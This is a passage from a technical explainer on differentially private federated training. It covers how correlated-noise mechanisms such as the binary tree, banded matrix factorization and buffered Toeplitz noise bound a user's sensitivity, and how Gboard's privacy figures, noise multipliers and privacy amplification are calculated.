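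Rounds 1 and 4 are the worst pair for two reasons. An update that arrives early appears in more rows of $CX$, and two updates that are close together overlap more. The same reasoning extends to any lower-triangular Toeplitz matrix (one with a constant value along each diagonal) whose entries are non-negative and never increase with distance from the diagonal. The worst pattern is then always

$$\pi^\star = \{1,\; 1+b,\; 1+2b,\; \dots,\; 1+(k-1)b\},$$

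in which the user joins as early and as often as the rules allow. Pillutla and colleagues credit the full proof to a 2024 paper by Nikita Kalinin and Christoph Lampert. To find the sensitivity of such a matrix, a program only has to add up $k$ of its columns and compute the length of the result.

### Preventing overlap with a band

The overlap disappears if every update has left $CX$ by the time the same user can return. In the six-round example, this means setting every entry more than two rows below the diagonal to zero:

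$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1&0&0&0&0&0\\ \tfrac12&1&0&0&0&0\\ \tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&0&0&0\\ 0&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&0&0\\ 0&0&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1&0\\ 0&0&0&\tfrac14&\tfrac12&1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Anna's update from round 1 now affects only rows 1 to 3, and her update from round 4 affects only rows 4 to 6. Each column has a squared length of $1 + \tfrac14 + \tfrac1{16} = 1.3125$, so the squared sensitivity is $2 \times 1.3125 = 2.625$.

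In general, a matrix with a band of width $b$ has non-zero entries only on the diagonal and the $b-1$ diagonals below it. Column $t$ is then zero from row $t+b$ onwards, which is the earliest row that the user's next update can enter. All the overlap terms vanish, which leaves

$$\mathrm{sens}(C)^2 = \zeta^2\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\sum_{t\in\pi}\lVert c_t\rVert^2 \;\le\; k\,\zeta^2\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}^2 .$$

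If all the columns have the same length, the two sides are equal and the sensitivity is $\sqrt k$ times the column length, multiplied by $\zeta$. A narrower band gives the same formula. If the columns differ in length, the calculation requires finding at most $k$ columns, at least $b$ apart, with the largest total squared length. This is a standard scheduling problem that can be solved in a number of steps proportional to $nk$.

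Restarting the noise every $b$ rounds also prevents overlap, but, as with the tree, each restart permanently leaves noise in the model. A banded $C$ lets the server keep cancelling earlier noise throughout the run. Pillutla and colleagues report that restarts work worse in practice than designing the noise for the whole run.

### The error in the 2021 analysis

The first analysis that Kairouz and colleagues published, at ICML 2021, did not count a user's repeat contributions to the same tree node. It therefore underestimated the sensitivity of a single tree that covers several epochs, and the stated privacy guarantees were stronger than those the algorithm provided.

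Kairouz and colleagues posted a corrected version in December 2021, with an erratum. They thank Yin-Tat Lee for independently finding the error and Thomas Steinke for a new method of calculating the privacy loss.

The correction follows from the matrix form of the tree, in which each row of $C$ stands for a block of rounds. If a user takes part $c(z)$ times during block $z$, their data can move the sum for that block by up to $c(z)\zeta$. The squared sensitivity is therefore

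$$\zeta^2 \max_{\pi\in\Pi} \sum_{z} c(z)^2 .$$

The corrected paper gives two ways to bound this sum when only $b$ and $k$ are known. The quicker one treats each level of the tree separately. A block of $L$ rounds can contain at most $\lceil L/b\rceil$ participations by the same user, so the method assumes that the user reaches this number in as many blocks as possible. It then sums the squares of the participation counts over all blocks and levels. The result can be too high because the worst participation pattern may differ between levels.

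Steinke's method analyzes the whole tree at once. It repeatedly splits the tree into smaller trees and checks every way to divide the participations between them, accounting for the empty rounds needed at each boundary. This gives a tighter bound but takes much longer to compute.

In simulations for their 2024 paper, McMahan and colleagues avoided this computation by using the early pattern $\pi^\star$ for the tree. This can only underestimate the tree's sensitivity, so any error would favour the tree over the newer methods they were testing. They found the value was correct for the trees they considered, but they have no proof that it always is.

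The error mattered most in runs with many epochs. In the 100-epoch CIFAR-10 run discussed earlier, each image appears once every 100 rounds, so a block of 8,192 rounds can contain the same image 82 times. That block adds $82^2 = 6{,}724$ to the sum, whereas 82 appearances in separate blocks would add only 82. This explains why the single tree needs a noise multiplier of 32 in that run, while a tree that restarts every epoch needs 7.

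Kairouz and colleagues corrected their results for the image datasets MNIST, CIFAR-10 and EMNIST. In long runs, DP-FTRL overtakes amplified DP-SGD at a higher $\varepsilon$ than first reported, though still below 15. The crossover point stayed the same in runs with few epochs. The Stack Overflow next-word prediction results did not change, because those experiments restarted the tree after every pass through the users.

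Gboard's published figures use the corrected method, and a large min separation keeps the effect of overlap small. In the Spanish model that Xu and colleagues trained for 1,900 rounds, a phone took part at most three times, at least 526 rounds apart. The tree has ten levels with blocks of 1 to 512 rounds, which are too short to contain two participations, so each level adds at most 3 to the squared sensitivity. The only complete block of 1,024 rounds can contain two participations and adds 4. The total is 34, and a noise multiplier of 7 then gives $\rho = 34/98 \approx 0.35$, as published. Without overlap the total would have been 32.

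### How phones enforce the limit

Google enforces min separation with a timer on each phone. After a phone takes part in a round, it cannot join another until a set time has passed. The server does not need to recognise individual phones, and no phone has to be available at a particular moment.

Xu and colleagues set the timer in multiples of 24 hours because phone availability follows a daily cycle. Suppose a phone charges every night and takes part at 2 a.m. A 36-hour timer would expire at 2 p.m. the next day, when the phone is probably in use, so the phone would have to wait until that night anyway.

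The timer is set in hours, but the privacy analysis uses min separation in rounds. The number of rounds that fit into the timer period depends on training speed, which varies with the number of available phones and the load on the system. Google therefore knows the min separation only after training. Xu and colleagues trained the Spanish model twice with a 144-hour timer, and the min separation was 526 rounds in the ordinary run and 349 in the slower run with secure aggregation.

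The privacy guarantee also depends on each phone applying the timer that limits how often it takes part. A faulty or modified phone could take part more often than the analysis assumes. Xu and colleagues state that this would not weaken the guarantee for anyone whose phone works correctly. Each user's guarantee depends on how often that user's own data enter the training run.

### The population ceiling

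However long the timer, the size of the population limits the min separation. No phone can appear twice in $b$ consecutive rounds, so those rounds need $b \times m$ different phones, where $m$ is the cohort size. With a population of $N$ phones,

$$b \le \frac{N}{m} .$$

For a million phones and $m = 6{,}500$, the ceiling is 153 rounds.

The min separation limits the number of participations. A phone that joins round 1 and returns as soon as it can will take part $\lceil n/b \rceil$ times in $n$ rounds, so $k$ is at most that number. With $b = 153$ and 3,000 rounds, a phone could take part up to 20 times. Xu and colleagues conclude that strong guarantees are difficult to achieve under these conditions.

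The table shows how close some of their next-word models came to the ceiling. All used a cohort size of 6,500, and the ceilings are calculated from their population estimates.

| Model | Timer (hours) | Population (millions) | Ceiling on $b$ | Actual $b$ | Rounds | Largest possible $k$ | Actual $k$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese, Portugal | 48 | 0.83 | 127 | 54 | 530 | 10 | 8 |
| French, France | 72 | 2.79 | 429 | 180 | 1,280 | 8 | 5 |
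| Spanish, Spain | 144 | 4.21 | 647 | 526 | 1,900 | 4 | 3 |
| English, India | 96 | 7.72 | 1,187 | 170 | 1,290 | 8 | 6 |
| English, US | 48 | 13 | 2,000 | 371 | 2,800 | 8 | 7 |
| Portuguese, Brazil | 144 | 16.6 | 2,553 | 909 | 3,600 | 4 | 3 |

Most models stayed far below the ceiling. To reach it, almost every phone would have to join once before any phone joined again. But phones that are often available rejoin as soon as their timers allow, while others have yet to take part. A server that collects encrypted data before training can avoid this problem by scheduling the users itself.

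In all six cases, the actual $k$ was lower than the largest possible value, because no phone returned at the first opportunity every time. Xu and colleagues calculate the exact $b$ and $k$ after training, so the published guarantee is stronger than it would be with the largest possible $k$.

A longer timer helps until the separation nears the ceiling. An earlier Spanish model, trained with a 24-hour timer, reached a min separation of 313 out of a possible 647. When Xu and colleagues increased the timer to 144 hours, the separation rose to 526 and $\rho$ fell from 0.81 to 0.35. Part of that improvement came from training for fewer rounds than the earlier model's 2,000. The timer was six times as long, but the separation was only 1.7 times as large. Xu and colleagues usually saw the separation grow in proportion to the timer at first, but a sixfold increase here would have brought it to almost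 three times the ceiling.

Larger cohorts lower the maximum possible min separation. In McMahan and colleagues' 2024 paper, the Brazilian Portuguese model had a min separation of 2,001 with a cohort size of 6,500, so no phone took part twice in 2,000 rounds. Raising the cohort size to 12,000 reduced the separation to 1,181, and some phones took part twice. But a larger cohort also allows more noise for the same accuracy, and in this case the added noise strengthened privacy more than the repeat participation weakened it.

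### Setting the separation too high or too low

Phones could count rounds instead of hours. Each phone would remember the last round it joined and wait until $b$ more rounds had passed, so Google would know the min separation in advance. McMahan and colleagues say this is possible, but that $b$ is hard to choose before training because the population and its availability keep changing.

If the min separation $b$ is too high, training can halt. Suppose a million phones train a model with 6,500 phones per round and $b = 200$ rounds. After 153 rounds, only 5,500 phones have not taken part, which is too few for another round. The others have to wait until at least round 201, which training cannot reach unless new phones appear. A timer that is too long also leaves the server short of phones, but the timers keep running while it waits, so training is only delayed.

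If $b$ is too low, phones participate again sooner than necessary. In 2,000 rounds, a min separation of 100 allows a phone to participate 20 times, while 500 allows four. The model receives the same number of updates either way, but with the lower separation more of them can come from the same people, and the privacy guarantee has to cover whoever contributes most.

A wrong estimate of $b$ causes problems even when phones use timers, because the server has to choose $C$ before training and the best $C$ depends on $b$ and $k$. McMahan and colleagues planned for a separation of 400 rounds in Spain and reached about 300. In Indonesia they also planned for 400 and reached about 440. In Brazil they planned for 1,000 and reached about twice that with the smaller cohort.

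The privacy guarantee remains valid in each case because Google calculates it from the actual participation. But if phones return sooner than planned, their updates overlap more than the design allows for, and the same noise gives a larger $\rho$. BandMF is especially sensitive to early returns because its band may then be wider than the actual separation. If phones return later than planned, $\rho$ is smaller than expected, but a matrix designed for the actual separation could have given the same protection with less noise.

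The length of the run also affects the maximum number of participations. McMahan and colleagues describe a run of 2,000 rounds with a min separation of 999, in which a phone can take part in rounds 1, 1,000 and 1,999. If training stops after round 1,998, no phone can take part more than twice. For a banded matrix with columns of equal norm, the last two rounds would raise the squared sensitivity by half but hardly improve the model.

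## The noise multiplier, cohort size and the final privacy figure

For a finished training run, $\rho$ depends only on the noise multiplier $\sigma$ and the sensitivity, which is determined by the matrix $C$ and how often users take part. The cohort size $m$ does not appear in the formula, but a larger cohort lets the server use a larger $\sigma$ without making the model worse.

### From noise to rho

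Let $S$ be the sensitivity in units of the clipping norm, so one user can change $CX$ by at most $S\zeta$. The server adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma\zeta$ to every entry. This noise has the same distribution in every direction, so only the component along the user's change matters. The attacker therefore has to tell whether a single number came from a Gaussian centred at 0 or from one centred at $S\zeta$.

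For two Gaussians with standard deviation $s$ and centres a distance $\Delta$ apart, the integral in the Rényi divergence works out to

$$\int p(x)^\alpha q(x)^{1-\alpha}\,dx = \exp\left(\frac{\alpha(\alpha-1)\Delta^2}{2s^2}\right).$$

Taking the logarithm and dividing by $\alpha-1$ leaves $\alpha\Delta^2/(2s^2)$. Since $\rho$ is the factor in front of $\alpha$,

$$\rho = \frac{(S\zeta)^2}{2(\sigma\zeta)^2} = \frac{S^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

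The clipping norm does not affect $\rho$, because raising it increases a user's largest possible effect and the noise by the same factor. Doubling the noise multiplier $\sigma$ divides $\rho$ by four.

McMahan and Thakurta announced Google's 2022 Spanish next-word model as, to their knowledge, the first production neural network trained directly on user data with a formal differential privacy guarantee. Training ran for 2,000 rounds using tree noise with $\sigma = 7$ and a minimum separation of 313 rounds between a phone's participations. Suppose a phone takes part six times, as early and as often as that allows. Each of the nine levels with blocks of up to 256 rounds adds 6 to the squared sensitivity, for a total of 54. The three complete blocks of 512 rounds contain two, two and one of its participations, which adds $4+4+1=9$. The complete block of 1,024 rounds contains four, which adds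 16. The total is 79, so $\rho = 79/98 \approx 0.81$, which matches the published value.

### From rho to epsilon

The simple conversion $\varepsilon = \rho + 2\sqrt{\rho\ln(1/\delta)}$ turns $\rho = 0.81$ into an $\varepsilon$ of about 9.4 at $\delta = 10^{-10}$. A tighter conversion searches for the best order $\alpha$:

$$\varepsilon = \min_{\alpha>1}\left[\rho\alpha + \frac{\ln\big(1/(\alpha\delta)\big)}{\alpha-1} + \ln\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)\right].$$

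The minimum is near $\alpha = 6.1$ and gives $\varepsilon \approx 8.9$.

Both conversions work for any procedure that satisfies $\rho$-zCDP. When the noise is Gaussian, an exact calculation gives a lower figure still. Pillutla and colleagues express it through Gaussian differential privacy. A procedure is $\mu$-GDP if telling apart its outputs on neighbouring datasets is no easier than telling apart single draws from $\mathcal N(0,1)$ and $\mathcal N(\mu,1)$. Here $\mu = S/\sigma = \sqrt{2\rho}$, and $\varepsilon$ is the solution of

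$$\delta = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right) - e^{\varepsilon}\,\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu}{2}-\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. For the Spanish model this gives $\varepsilon \approx 8.55$. The same model with the same noise therefore has an $\varepsilon$ of 9.4, 8.9 or 8.55, depending on the conversion.

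Xu and colleagues list both $\rho$ and $\varepsilon$ for the Gboard models that re-rank candidate words as a person types. Their $\varepsilon$ values fit the exact curve and are about 10% below those from the simple formula:

| Re-ranking model | $\rho$ | $\varepsilon$ from the simple formula | Published $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian | 0.32 | 5.7 | 5.13 |
| French | 0.61 | 8.1 | 7.31 |
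| German | 0.89 | 9.9 | 9.01 |
| Portuguese, Portugal | 0.99 | 10.5 | 9.56 |

The choice of $\delta$ matters more. At $\delta = 10^{-6}$, the simple formula gives the Spanish model an $\varepsilon$ of 7.5 instead of 9.4. Comparing $\rho$ values avoids both problems.

### Noise multipliers from different mechanisms

A noise multiplier of 7 can give very different levels of privacy. With independent noise and one participation per user, it gives $\rho = 1/98 \approx 0.01$, but in the Spanish model it gave a $\rho$ about 80 times as large.

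The multiplier also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. If the server doubles every entry of $C$, $\sigma$ has to double to keep $\rho$ the same, but the noise in the model does not change. Two researchers could therefore report multipliers of 7 and 14 for the same algorithm.

Some papers put ones on the diagonal of $C$, and others rescale its columns to length 1. Pillutla and colleagues define the multiplier relative to the sensitivity instead of the clipping norm, so that $\rho = 1/(2\sigma^2)$ for every mechanism. By their definition, the Spanish model's multiplier is $7/\sqrt{79} \approx 0.79$.

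A lower multiplier does not necessarily mean weaker privacy, even under the same convention. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training an English keyboard model for 5,000 rounds. In Google's older system, a phone could take part up to eight times, at least 561 rounds apart, and reaching $\rho = 0.232$ would have required a multiplier of 9.54. In the newer system, which collects encrypted data before training starts, a phone could take part up to three times, at least 1,822 rounds apart, and a multiplier of 5.16 gave the same $\rho$. The ratio of the two multipliers understates the gain in accuracy, because noise designed for fewer participations also cancels better.

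### Larger cohorts

The server divides the sum of the clipped updates by $m$, so the underlying noise in the average has standard deviation $\sigma\zeta/m$. If $m$ and $\sigma$ grow by the same factor, this noise stays the same. As long as users take part no more often than before, $\rho$ is divided by the square of that factor.

Raising the cohort size $m$ and the noise multiplier $\sigma$ in proportion is useful only if the model learns as well with the larger cohort. Xu and colleagues hypothesize that, given enough data, this does not make the final model noticeably worse. They tested the hypothesis on more than three Gboard language tasks, comparing a run with 500 phones per round and a multiplier of 0.54 to one with 6,500 phones and a multiplier of 7. Both settings put almost the same noise in the average. With the larger cohort, the model learned faster at the start and its final accuracy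 was similar or slightly better.

The result supports a way to choose the settings that takes little computation. Xu and colleagues recommend simulating training with small cohorts on public data to find the largest multiplier that still gives an acceptable model. Engineers can then raise $m$ and $\sigma$ together until $\rho$ meets the privacy target. If the system cannot supply enough phones, they have to raise $\sigma$ alone and accept a worse model.

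The test increased cohort size thirteenfold in small language models, so it is weak evidence about much larger cohorts. One obstacle to going further is that every round needs more updates. These extra updates do not shorten training proportionally because, as Daly and colleagues note, each further increase in cohort size speeds up learning per round by less.

With larger cohorts, phones also take part again sooner. At 500 phones per round, Spain's estimated 4.21 million phones would last 8,420 rounds before any had to repeat. In a run of 1,900 rounds, each phone could therefore take part at most once, for a squared sensitivity of 11, and a multiplier of 0.54 would give $\rho \approx 19$. At 6,500 phones per round, some phones took part three times, which raised the squared sensitivity to 34, but the multiplier of 7 brought $\rho$ down to 0.35. The larger cohort thus reduced $\rho$ by a factor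 of 54, which would have been 168 without repeat participation.

### When one more participation cancels the gain

Participations come in whole numbers, so a slightly longer run or slightly larger cohort can suddenly require more noise. Daly and colleagues plot this effect on the signal-to-noise ratio $m/\sigma$ for 10 million users, a target of $\rho = 0.5$ and BLT noise with three buffers. For a fixed total number of updates, the ratio rises with the cohort size, but it drops whenever the total becomes large enough to raise the maximum number of participations by one.

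A simplified calculation shows how large the drop can be. Suppose a user's participations do not overlap in $CX$ and all columns of $C$ have the same length, so the required multiplier grows as $\sqrt k$. In 2,000 rounds with 5,000 users each, 10 million users take part exactly once. With 6,500 users per round, some have to take part twice, so $\sigma$ must grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$ and the signal-to-noise ratio falls by 8%, even though the cohort is 30% larger. The ratio recovers when the cohort reaches about 7,070 users. At 10,000, everyone takes part exactly twice, and the ratio is 41% higher than with 5,000.

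Daly and colleagues therefore suggest choosing a total number of updates just below one of these jumps. This works best when the server can schedule users evenly, which it cannot do with timers on phones. The best settings also depend on the model, since a high signal-to-noise ratio helps little if training has too few rounds to converge. Daly and colleagues tested only one configuration per model.

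### Why correlated noise complicates amplification

All the privacy figures so far assume that an attacker may know who took part in each round. The operator of a data centre can often keep that secret, and privacy amplification then lowers $\varepsilon$ for the same noise. But the usual proof of amplification requires independent noise in each round, so it does not cover the correlated noise in DP-FTRL.

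Suppose the server draws each user with probability $q$ in every round. In the worst case, Anna's updates all have length $\zeta$ and point the same way. If $\pi$ is the set of rounds for which the server draws her, her data shift $CX$ by $\zeta\sum_{t\in\pi}c_t$ in that direction, where $c_t$ is column $t$ of $C$. The attacker does not know $\pi$, so the noisy output follows a mixture over all possible sets:

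$$P = \sum_{\pi} q^{|\pi|}(1-q)^{n-|\pi|}\;\mathcal N\Big(\zeta\sum_{t\in\pi}c_t,\;\sigma^2\zeta^2 I\Big).$$

Without the user's data, the output follows $Q = \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2\zeta^2 I)$. With independent noise, each $c_t$ has a single non-zero entry, so $P$ is a product with one factor per round. The privacy loss $\ln(P/Q)$ is then a sum of per-round losses, which standard software can add up.

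With correlated noise, the columns overlap. An unusually large first output suggests that Anna took part in round 1, which changes what the attacker expects in round 2 if her first update is still present there. $P$ no longer splits by round, and a run of 2,000 rounds has $2^{2000}$ possible sets $\pi$.

### How BandMF restores the proof

BandMF avoids the overlap with a banded matrix and a matching sampling scheme. Pillutla and colleagues describe this scheme, block-cyclic Poisson sampling. The server divides the $N$ users into $b$ equal groups and cycles through them in a fixed order. In each round it draws users only from the current group, each with probability $mb/N$, so the expected cohort size is $m$.

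Anna's group is eligible for sampling once every $b$ rounds. As with min separation, a band of width $b$ keeps her updates in separate rows of $CX$. The whole run is therefore at least as private as DP-SGD with $n/b$ steps, sampling probability $mb/N$ and noise multiplier $\sigma/\lVert C\rVert_{\text{col}}$. Existing DP-SGD software can calculate that guarantee.

The band width involves a trade-off. For a million users, an expected cohort of 1,000 and 2,000 rounds, the choices look like this:

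| Band width $b$ | Turns for Anna's group | Chance of drawing her at each turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 200 | 1% |
| 100 | 20 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 2 | 100% |

The user takes part twice on average, whatever the band width $b$. A wider band cancels more noise but makes the user's participation easier to guess. At $b = 1$ the method is ordinary DP-SGD, and at $b = 1{,}000$ participation is no longer random. In a 2,048-step example, Pillutla and colleagues found that amplification made the best band narrower at $\varepsilon = 1$ but barely changed its width at $\varepsilon = 10$.

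### Amplification for other matrices

*Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2023) analyses amplification for any lower-triangular $C$ and includes the first amplification result for the binary tree. Its main tool, conditional composition, treats the rounds one at a time. It bounds how much the earlier outputs can reveal about when Anna took part, then analyses the next output as a mixture of Gaussians with probabilities adjusted accordingly. The guarantee is nearly tight as $\varepsilon$ approaches zero.

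In balls-in-bins sampling, also called random allocation, the server randomly assigns each user to one of $b$ batches and reuses those batches in every epoch. Each user then has only $b$ possible participation patterns, compared with $2^n$ under Poisson sampling. Each user also takes part exactly once per epoch, whereas under Poisson sampling, on average, more than a third of users miss each epoch.

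*Near Exact Privacy Amplification for Matrix Mechanisms* (2024) calculates the guarantee for this scheme by Monte Carlo simulation, which draws many random outputs, computes the privacy loss for each, and estimates $\delta$ for a chosen $\varepsilon$. The simulation works for any correlation pattern, but a very small $\delta$ requires very many samples, because an event with probability $10^{-10}$ will probably not occur even once in a billion draws. The paper tested its training method only on a small model.

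*Sampling-Free Privacy Accounting for Matrix Mechanisms under Random Allocation* (2026) replaces the simulation with a deterministic calculation. Random allocation is difficult to analyse even with independent noise, because learning that Anna is in batch 3 rules out every other batch, so the losses in different rounds depend on each other. But with independent noise, each possible batch assignment affects different outputs, so an analysis can treat the assignments separately. Correlated noise prevents this. One of the paper's methods replaces the true distributions with a more pessimistic pair that can be analysed round by round. Standard accounting software can then compute a valid bound, though it may be looser than the one simulation would give.

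*Privacy Amplification for BandMF via b-Min-Sep Subsampling* (Dong and Ganesh, 2026) improves on the fixed groups of BandMF by drawing users at random, with any two rounds for the same user at least $b$ rounds apart. Poisson and balls-in-bins sampling are special cases of this scheme. It matches block-cyclic sampling when the noise is large and gives strictly better guarantees at medium and low noise, probably because fixed groups let an attacker know in which rounds a given user could have taken part. Computing the guarantee still relies on Monte Carlo simulation.

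In the simplest form of correlated noise, each round cancels a fraction $\lambda$ of the previous round's noise. *Optimization Risk Bounds for Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks Trained by DP-SGD with Correlated Noise* (2026) derives an explicit bound on the noise multiplier this noise requires when every batch is a random sample of fixed size.

These guarantees apply only if the training program samples users as the proof assumes. Pillutla and colleagues criticise the common practice of shuffling the data but reporting the $\varepsilon$ for Poisson sampling. Shuffling provides less privacy, and a better proof could not change that.

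### When DP-SGD still wins

Amplification helps most when $\varepsilon$ is already small. If a single release satisfies $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differential privacy and the server includes each record with probability $q$, the amplified value is

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\big(1 + q\,(e^{\varepsilon}-1)\big).$$

With a sampling rate of $q = 0.001$, amplification reduces an $\varepsilon$ of 1 to about 0.0017, a factor of nearly 600, but reduces an $\varepsilon$ of 10 only to 3.1. The benefit of correlated noise doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ in this way, so DP-SGD with amplification can be better than correlated noise without it when the privacy requirement is strict.

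Pillutla and colleagues reproduce an image-classification experiment on CIFAR-10 in which correlated noise without amplification and DP-SGD with amplification were about equally accurate near $\varepsilon = 3$. At larger $\varepsilon$, correlated noise without amplification was more accurate. Correlated noise with amplification was more accurate than amplified DP-SGD at every $\varepsilon$ tested.

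Pillutla and colleagues see little or no benefit from correlated noise when training combines strict privacy, many epochs and batches that contain a large share of the data. *DP-λCGD* (Kalinin, McKenna and colleagues, 2026) separates the last two conditions, using the simple scheme with a single cancellation fraction $\lambda$. As batches grew towards the full dataset, the $\lambda$ that minimized RmsLoss approached zero, which is DP-SGD. But when the batch size was fixed and training ran for more epochs, the most accurate models used a larger $\lambda$, so a long run alone does not favour DP-SGD.

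They also found that correlated noise can be better under very strict privacy if it has amplification too. On CIFAR-10, with batches of 128 images and ten epochs, their method with balls-in-bins sampling was more accurate than DP-SGD with Poisson sampling at every $\varepsilon$ they tested, down to $\tfrac14$, even though Poisson sampling gives DP-SGD stronger amplification. The best $\lambda$ was smaller than the one that minimized RmsLoss, even after they adjusted that loss for amplification.

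For phones that connect on their own schedule, correlated noise without amplification remains the practical choice. Google's newer system could in principle add amplification, because the server has all the data before training begins. But Daly and colleagues explain that the engineers who run the system can see which encrypted uploads each round uses. To hide this, they propose verifiably shuffling the uploads, or fetching more than a round needs and secretly using only some of them. Either change would lower $\rho$ without adding noise.

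## Generating correlated noise cheaply: banded and buffered mechanisms

To use correlated noise, the server computes one row of $C^{-1}Z$ in every round. For a general matrix $C$, row $t$ is a weighted sum of the fresh noise vectors $z_1, \dots, z_t$. Each vector has one entry per model parameter, and the coefficients of the sum change from round to round, so the server has to keep every vector until training ends. Storing the noise for $n$ rounds therefore takes $n$ times the memory of the model.

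The Gboard models that McMahan and colleagues trained for their 2024 paper have about 6.4 million weights, so one noise vector takes up 25.6 megabytes at 32 bits per number. Over 2,000 rounds, the methods compare as follows:

| Method | Vectors stored | Memory for 6.4 million weights | Memory for a billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| General matrix | 2,000 | 51 GB | 8 TB |
| BandMF with a band of 400 | about 400 | 10 GB | 1.6 TB |
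| Tree | about 11 | 0.28 GB | 44 GB |
| BLT with four buffers | 4 | 0.10 GB | 16 GB |

*Efficient and Near-Optimal Noise Generation for Streaming Differential Privacy* (Dvijotham, McMahan and colleagues, 2024) considers a run of a million rounds for a model with ten billion weights. A general matrix would need over 40 petabytes of storage.

If the server saved the random seed and regenerated old noise when needed, it would have to generate $t$ noise vectors in round $t$, or about two million over a run of 2,000 rounds.

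### BandMF

Choquette-Choo, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *(Amplified) Banded Matrix Factorization*, proposed BandMF, in which $C$ is zero outside a band of width $\hat b$. A band no wider than the min separation $b$ keeps a user's successive updates in separate rows of $CX$. It also saves memory. Let $\hat z_t$ be row $t$ of $C^{-1}Z$, the correlated noise for round $t$ before scaling by the clipping norm. Since $C\hat Z = Z$, the server can solve for one row at a time:

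$$\hat z_t = \frac{1}{C_{t,t}}\left(z_t - \sum_{i=1}^{\hat b-1} C_{t,t-i}\,\hat z_{t-i}\right),$$

leaving out terms from before round 1. The server therefore stores only the last $\hat b - 1$ vectors of correlated noise.

The earlier six-round example had a band of width 3 with the entries $1, \tfrac12, \tfrac14$, which gives $\hat z_t = z_t - \tfrac12\hat z_{t-1} - \tfrac14\hat z_{t-2}$. Working this out for round 4 gives

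$$\hat z_4 = z_4 - \tfrac12 z_3 + \tfrac18 z_1 .$$

The noise from round 1 is still present, although the band is only three rounds wide, because the inverse of a banded matrix is generally not banded. The stored vectors already contain the part of the old noise that the server needs.

The band also makes the matrix easier to optimize. We again optimize over $W = C^\top C$, but now set every entry $\hat b$ or more places from the diagonal to zero. The problem stays convex, and Choquette-Choo and colleagues prove that every such $W$ has a banded factor $C$. They also fix the diagonal of $W$ at 1, which gives every column of $C$ length 1. If the band is no wider than the min separation, all candidate matrices then have the same sensitivity, so there is no need to search for the worst participation pattern. The same matrix works for any $k$, and requiring equal column lengths adds little noise.

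Banded mechanisms still need considerable computation and memory. Strong privacy requires a large min separation, so bands in federated training are often hundreds of rounds wide. The optimization also has to process an $n \times n$ matrix. McKenna (2025), in *Scaling up the Banded Matrix Factorization Mechanism for Differentially Private ML*, puts the practical limits of the original BandMF at about 10,000 rounds and 10 million weights. McKenna's version gives each diagonal of $C$ a single value, which leaves only $\hat b$ numbers to optimize. This banded Toeplitz design works for much longer runs, but the server still has to store about $\hat b$ vectors.

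### BLT: storing decayed sums of past noise

If each coefficient of a Toeplitz matrix is a fixed fraction $q$ of the one before, the weighted sum of past noise in each round is $q$ times the previous round's sum plus one new term. The server can therefore compute it by updating a single stored vector. This doesn't work for the square-root factorization, because its coefficients shrink roughly as $1/\sqrt t$ and no fixed number of stored vectors is enough to compute the sums exactly.

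The buffered linear Toeplitz mechanism (BLT) of Dvijotham and colleagues uses a sum of several such sequences to approximate slowly shrinking coefficients. With $d$ buffers, the entries of $C$ at distance $i$ below the diagonal are

$$c_0 = 1, \qquad c_i = \sum_{j=1}^{d} \omega_j\,\theta_j^{\,i-1} \quad\text{for } i \ge 1 .$$

The decay $\theta_j$ is a number between 0 and 1 (unrelated to the model weights $\theta_t$), and $\omega_j$ is a positive scale. Each buffer $s_j$ is a vector the size of the model and starts at zero. In every round, the server draws fresh noise $z_t$ and performs two updates, in a form that McMahan and colleagues derived:

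$$\hat z_t = z_t - \sum_{j=1}^d \omega_j\, s_{j}, \qquad\text{then}\qquad s_{j} \leftarrow \theta_j\, s_{j} + \hat z_t \ \text{ for each } j .$$

It adds $\zeta\hat z_t$ to the sum of the clipped updates and discards $z_t$.

These updates give the intended noise because, before round $t$, buffer $j$ contains $\hat z_{t-1} + \theta_j \hat z_{t-2} + \theta_j^2 \hat z_{t-3} + \cdots$. The sum of the buffers, each multiplied by its scale, is $c_1\hat z_{t-1} + c_2 \hat z_{t-2} + \cdots$. The first update is therefore a rearrangement of row $t$ of $C\hat Z = Z$.

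### Three rounds by hand

Take a model with one weight and a BLT with one buffer, where $\omega = 0.5$ and $\theta = 0.8$. The coefficients of $C$ are $1, 0.5, 0.4, 0.32, \dots$. Suppose the fresh noise in the first three rounds is 2, −1 and 3.

| Round | Fresh noise | Noise added to the update | Buffer afterwards | Noise in the running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 − 0.5 × 0 = 2 | 0.8 × 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 |
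| 2 | −1 | −1 − 0.5 × 2 = −2 | 0.8 × 2 − 2 = −0.4 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 − 0.5 × (−0.4) = 3.2 | 0.8 × (−0.4) + 3.2 = 2.88 | 3.2 |

Round 3 adds the noise $z_3 - 0.5z_2 - 0.15z_1$, which brings the noise in the running total to $z_3 + 0.5z_2 + 0.35z_1$. The server has cancelled half of $z_2$ and 65% of $z_1$ without storing either.

The cancellation requires larger fresh noise because the first column of $C$ has squared length $1 + 0.25 + 0.16 = 1.41$. For a user who takes part once, the variance in the third total at equal privacy is therefore $1.41 \times (1 + 0.25 + 0.1225) \approx 1.94$ units, compared with 3 units for independent noise and 1.93 for the square-root factorization.

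### Why the inverse is also a BLT

In the example, the coefficients of $C^{-1}$ are $1, -0.5, -0.15, -0.045, \dots$. From the third onward, each is 0.3 times the one before, so $C^{-1}$ has the form of a one-buffer BLT with scale $-0.5$ and decay $0.3$.

The general result follows from writing the coefficients as a power series, $c_0 + c_1x + c_2x^2 + \cdots$. Multiplying two lower-triangular Toeplitz matrices is equivalent to multiplying their series, so the series for $C^{-1}$ is one divided by the series for $C$. For one buffer,

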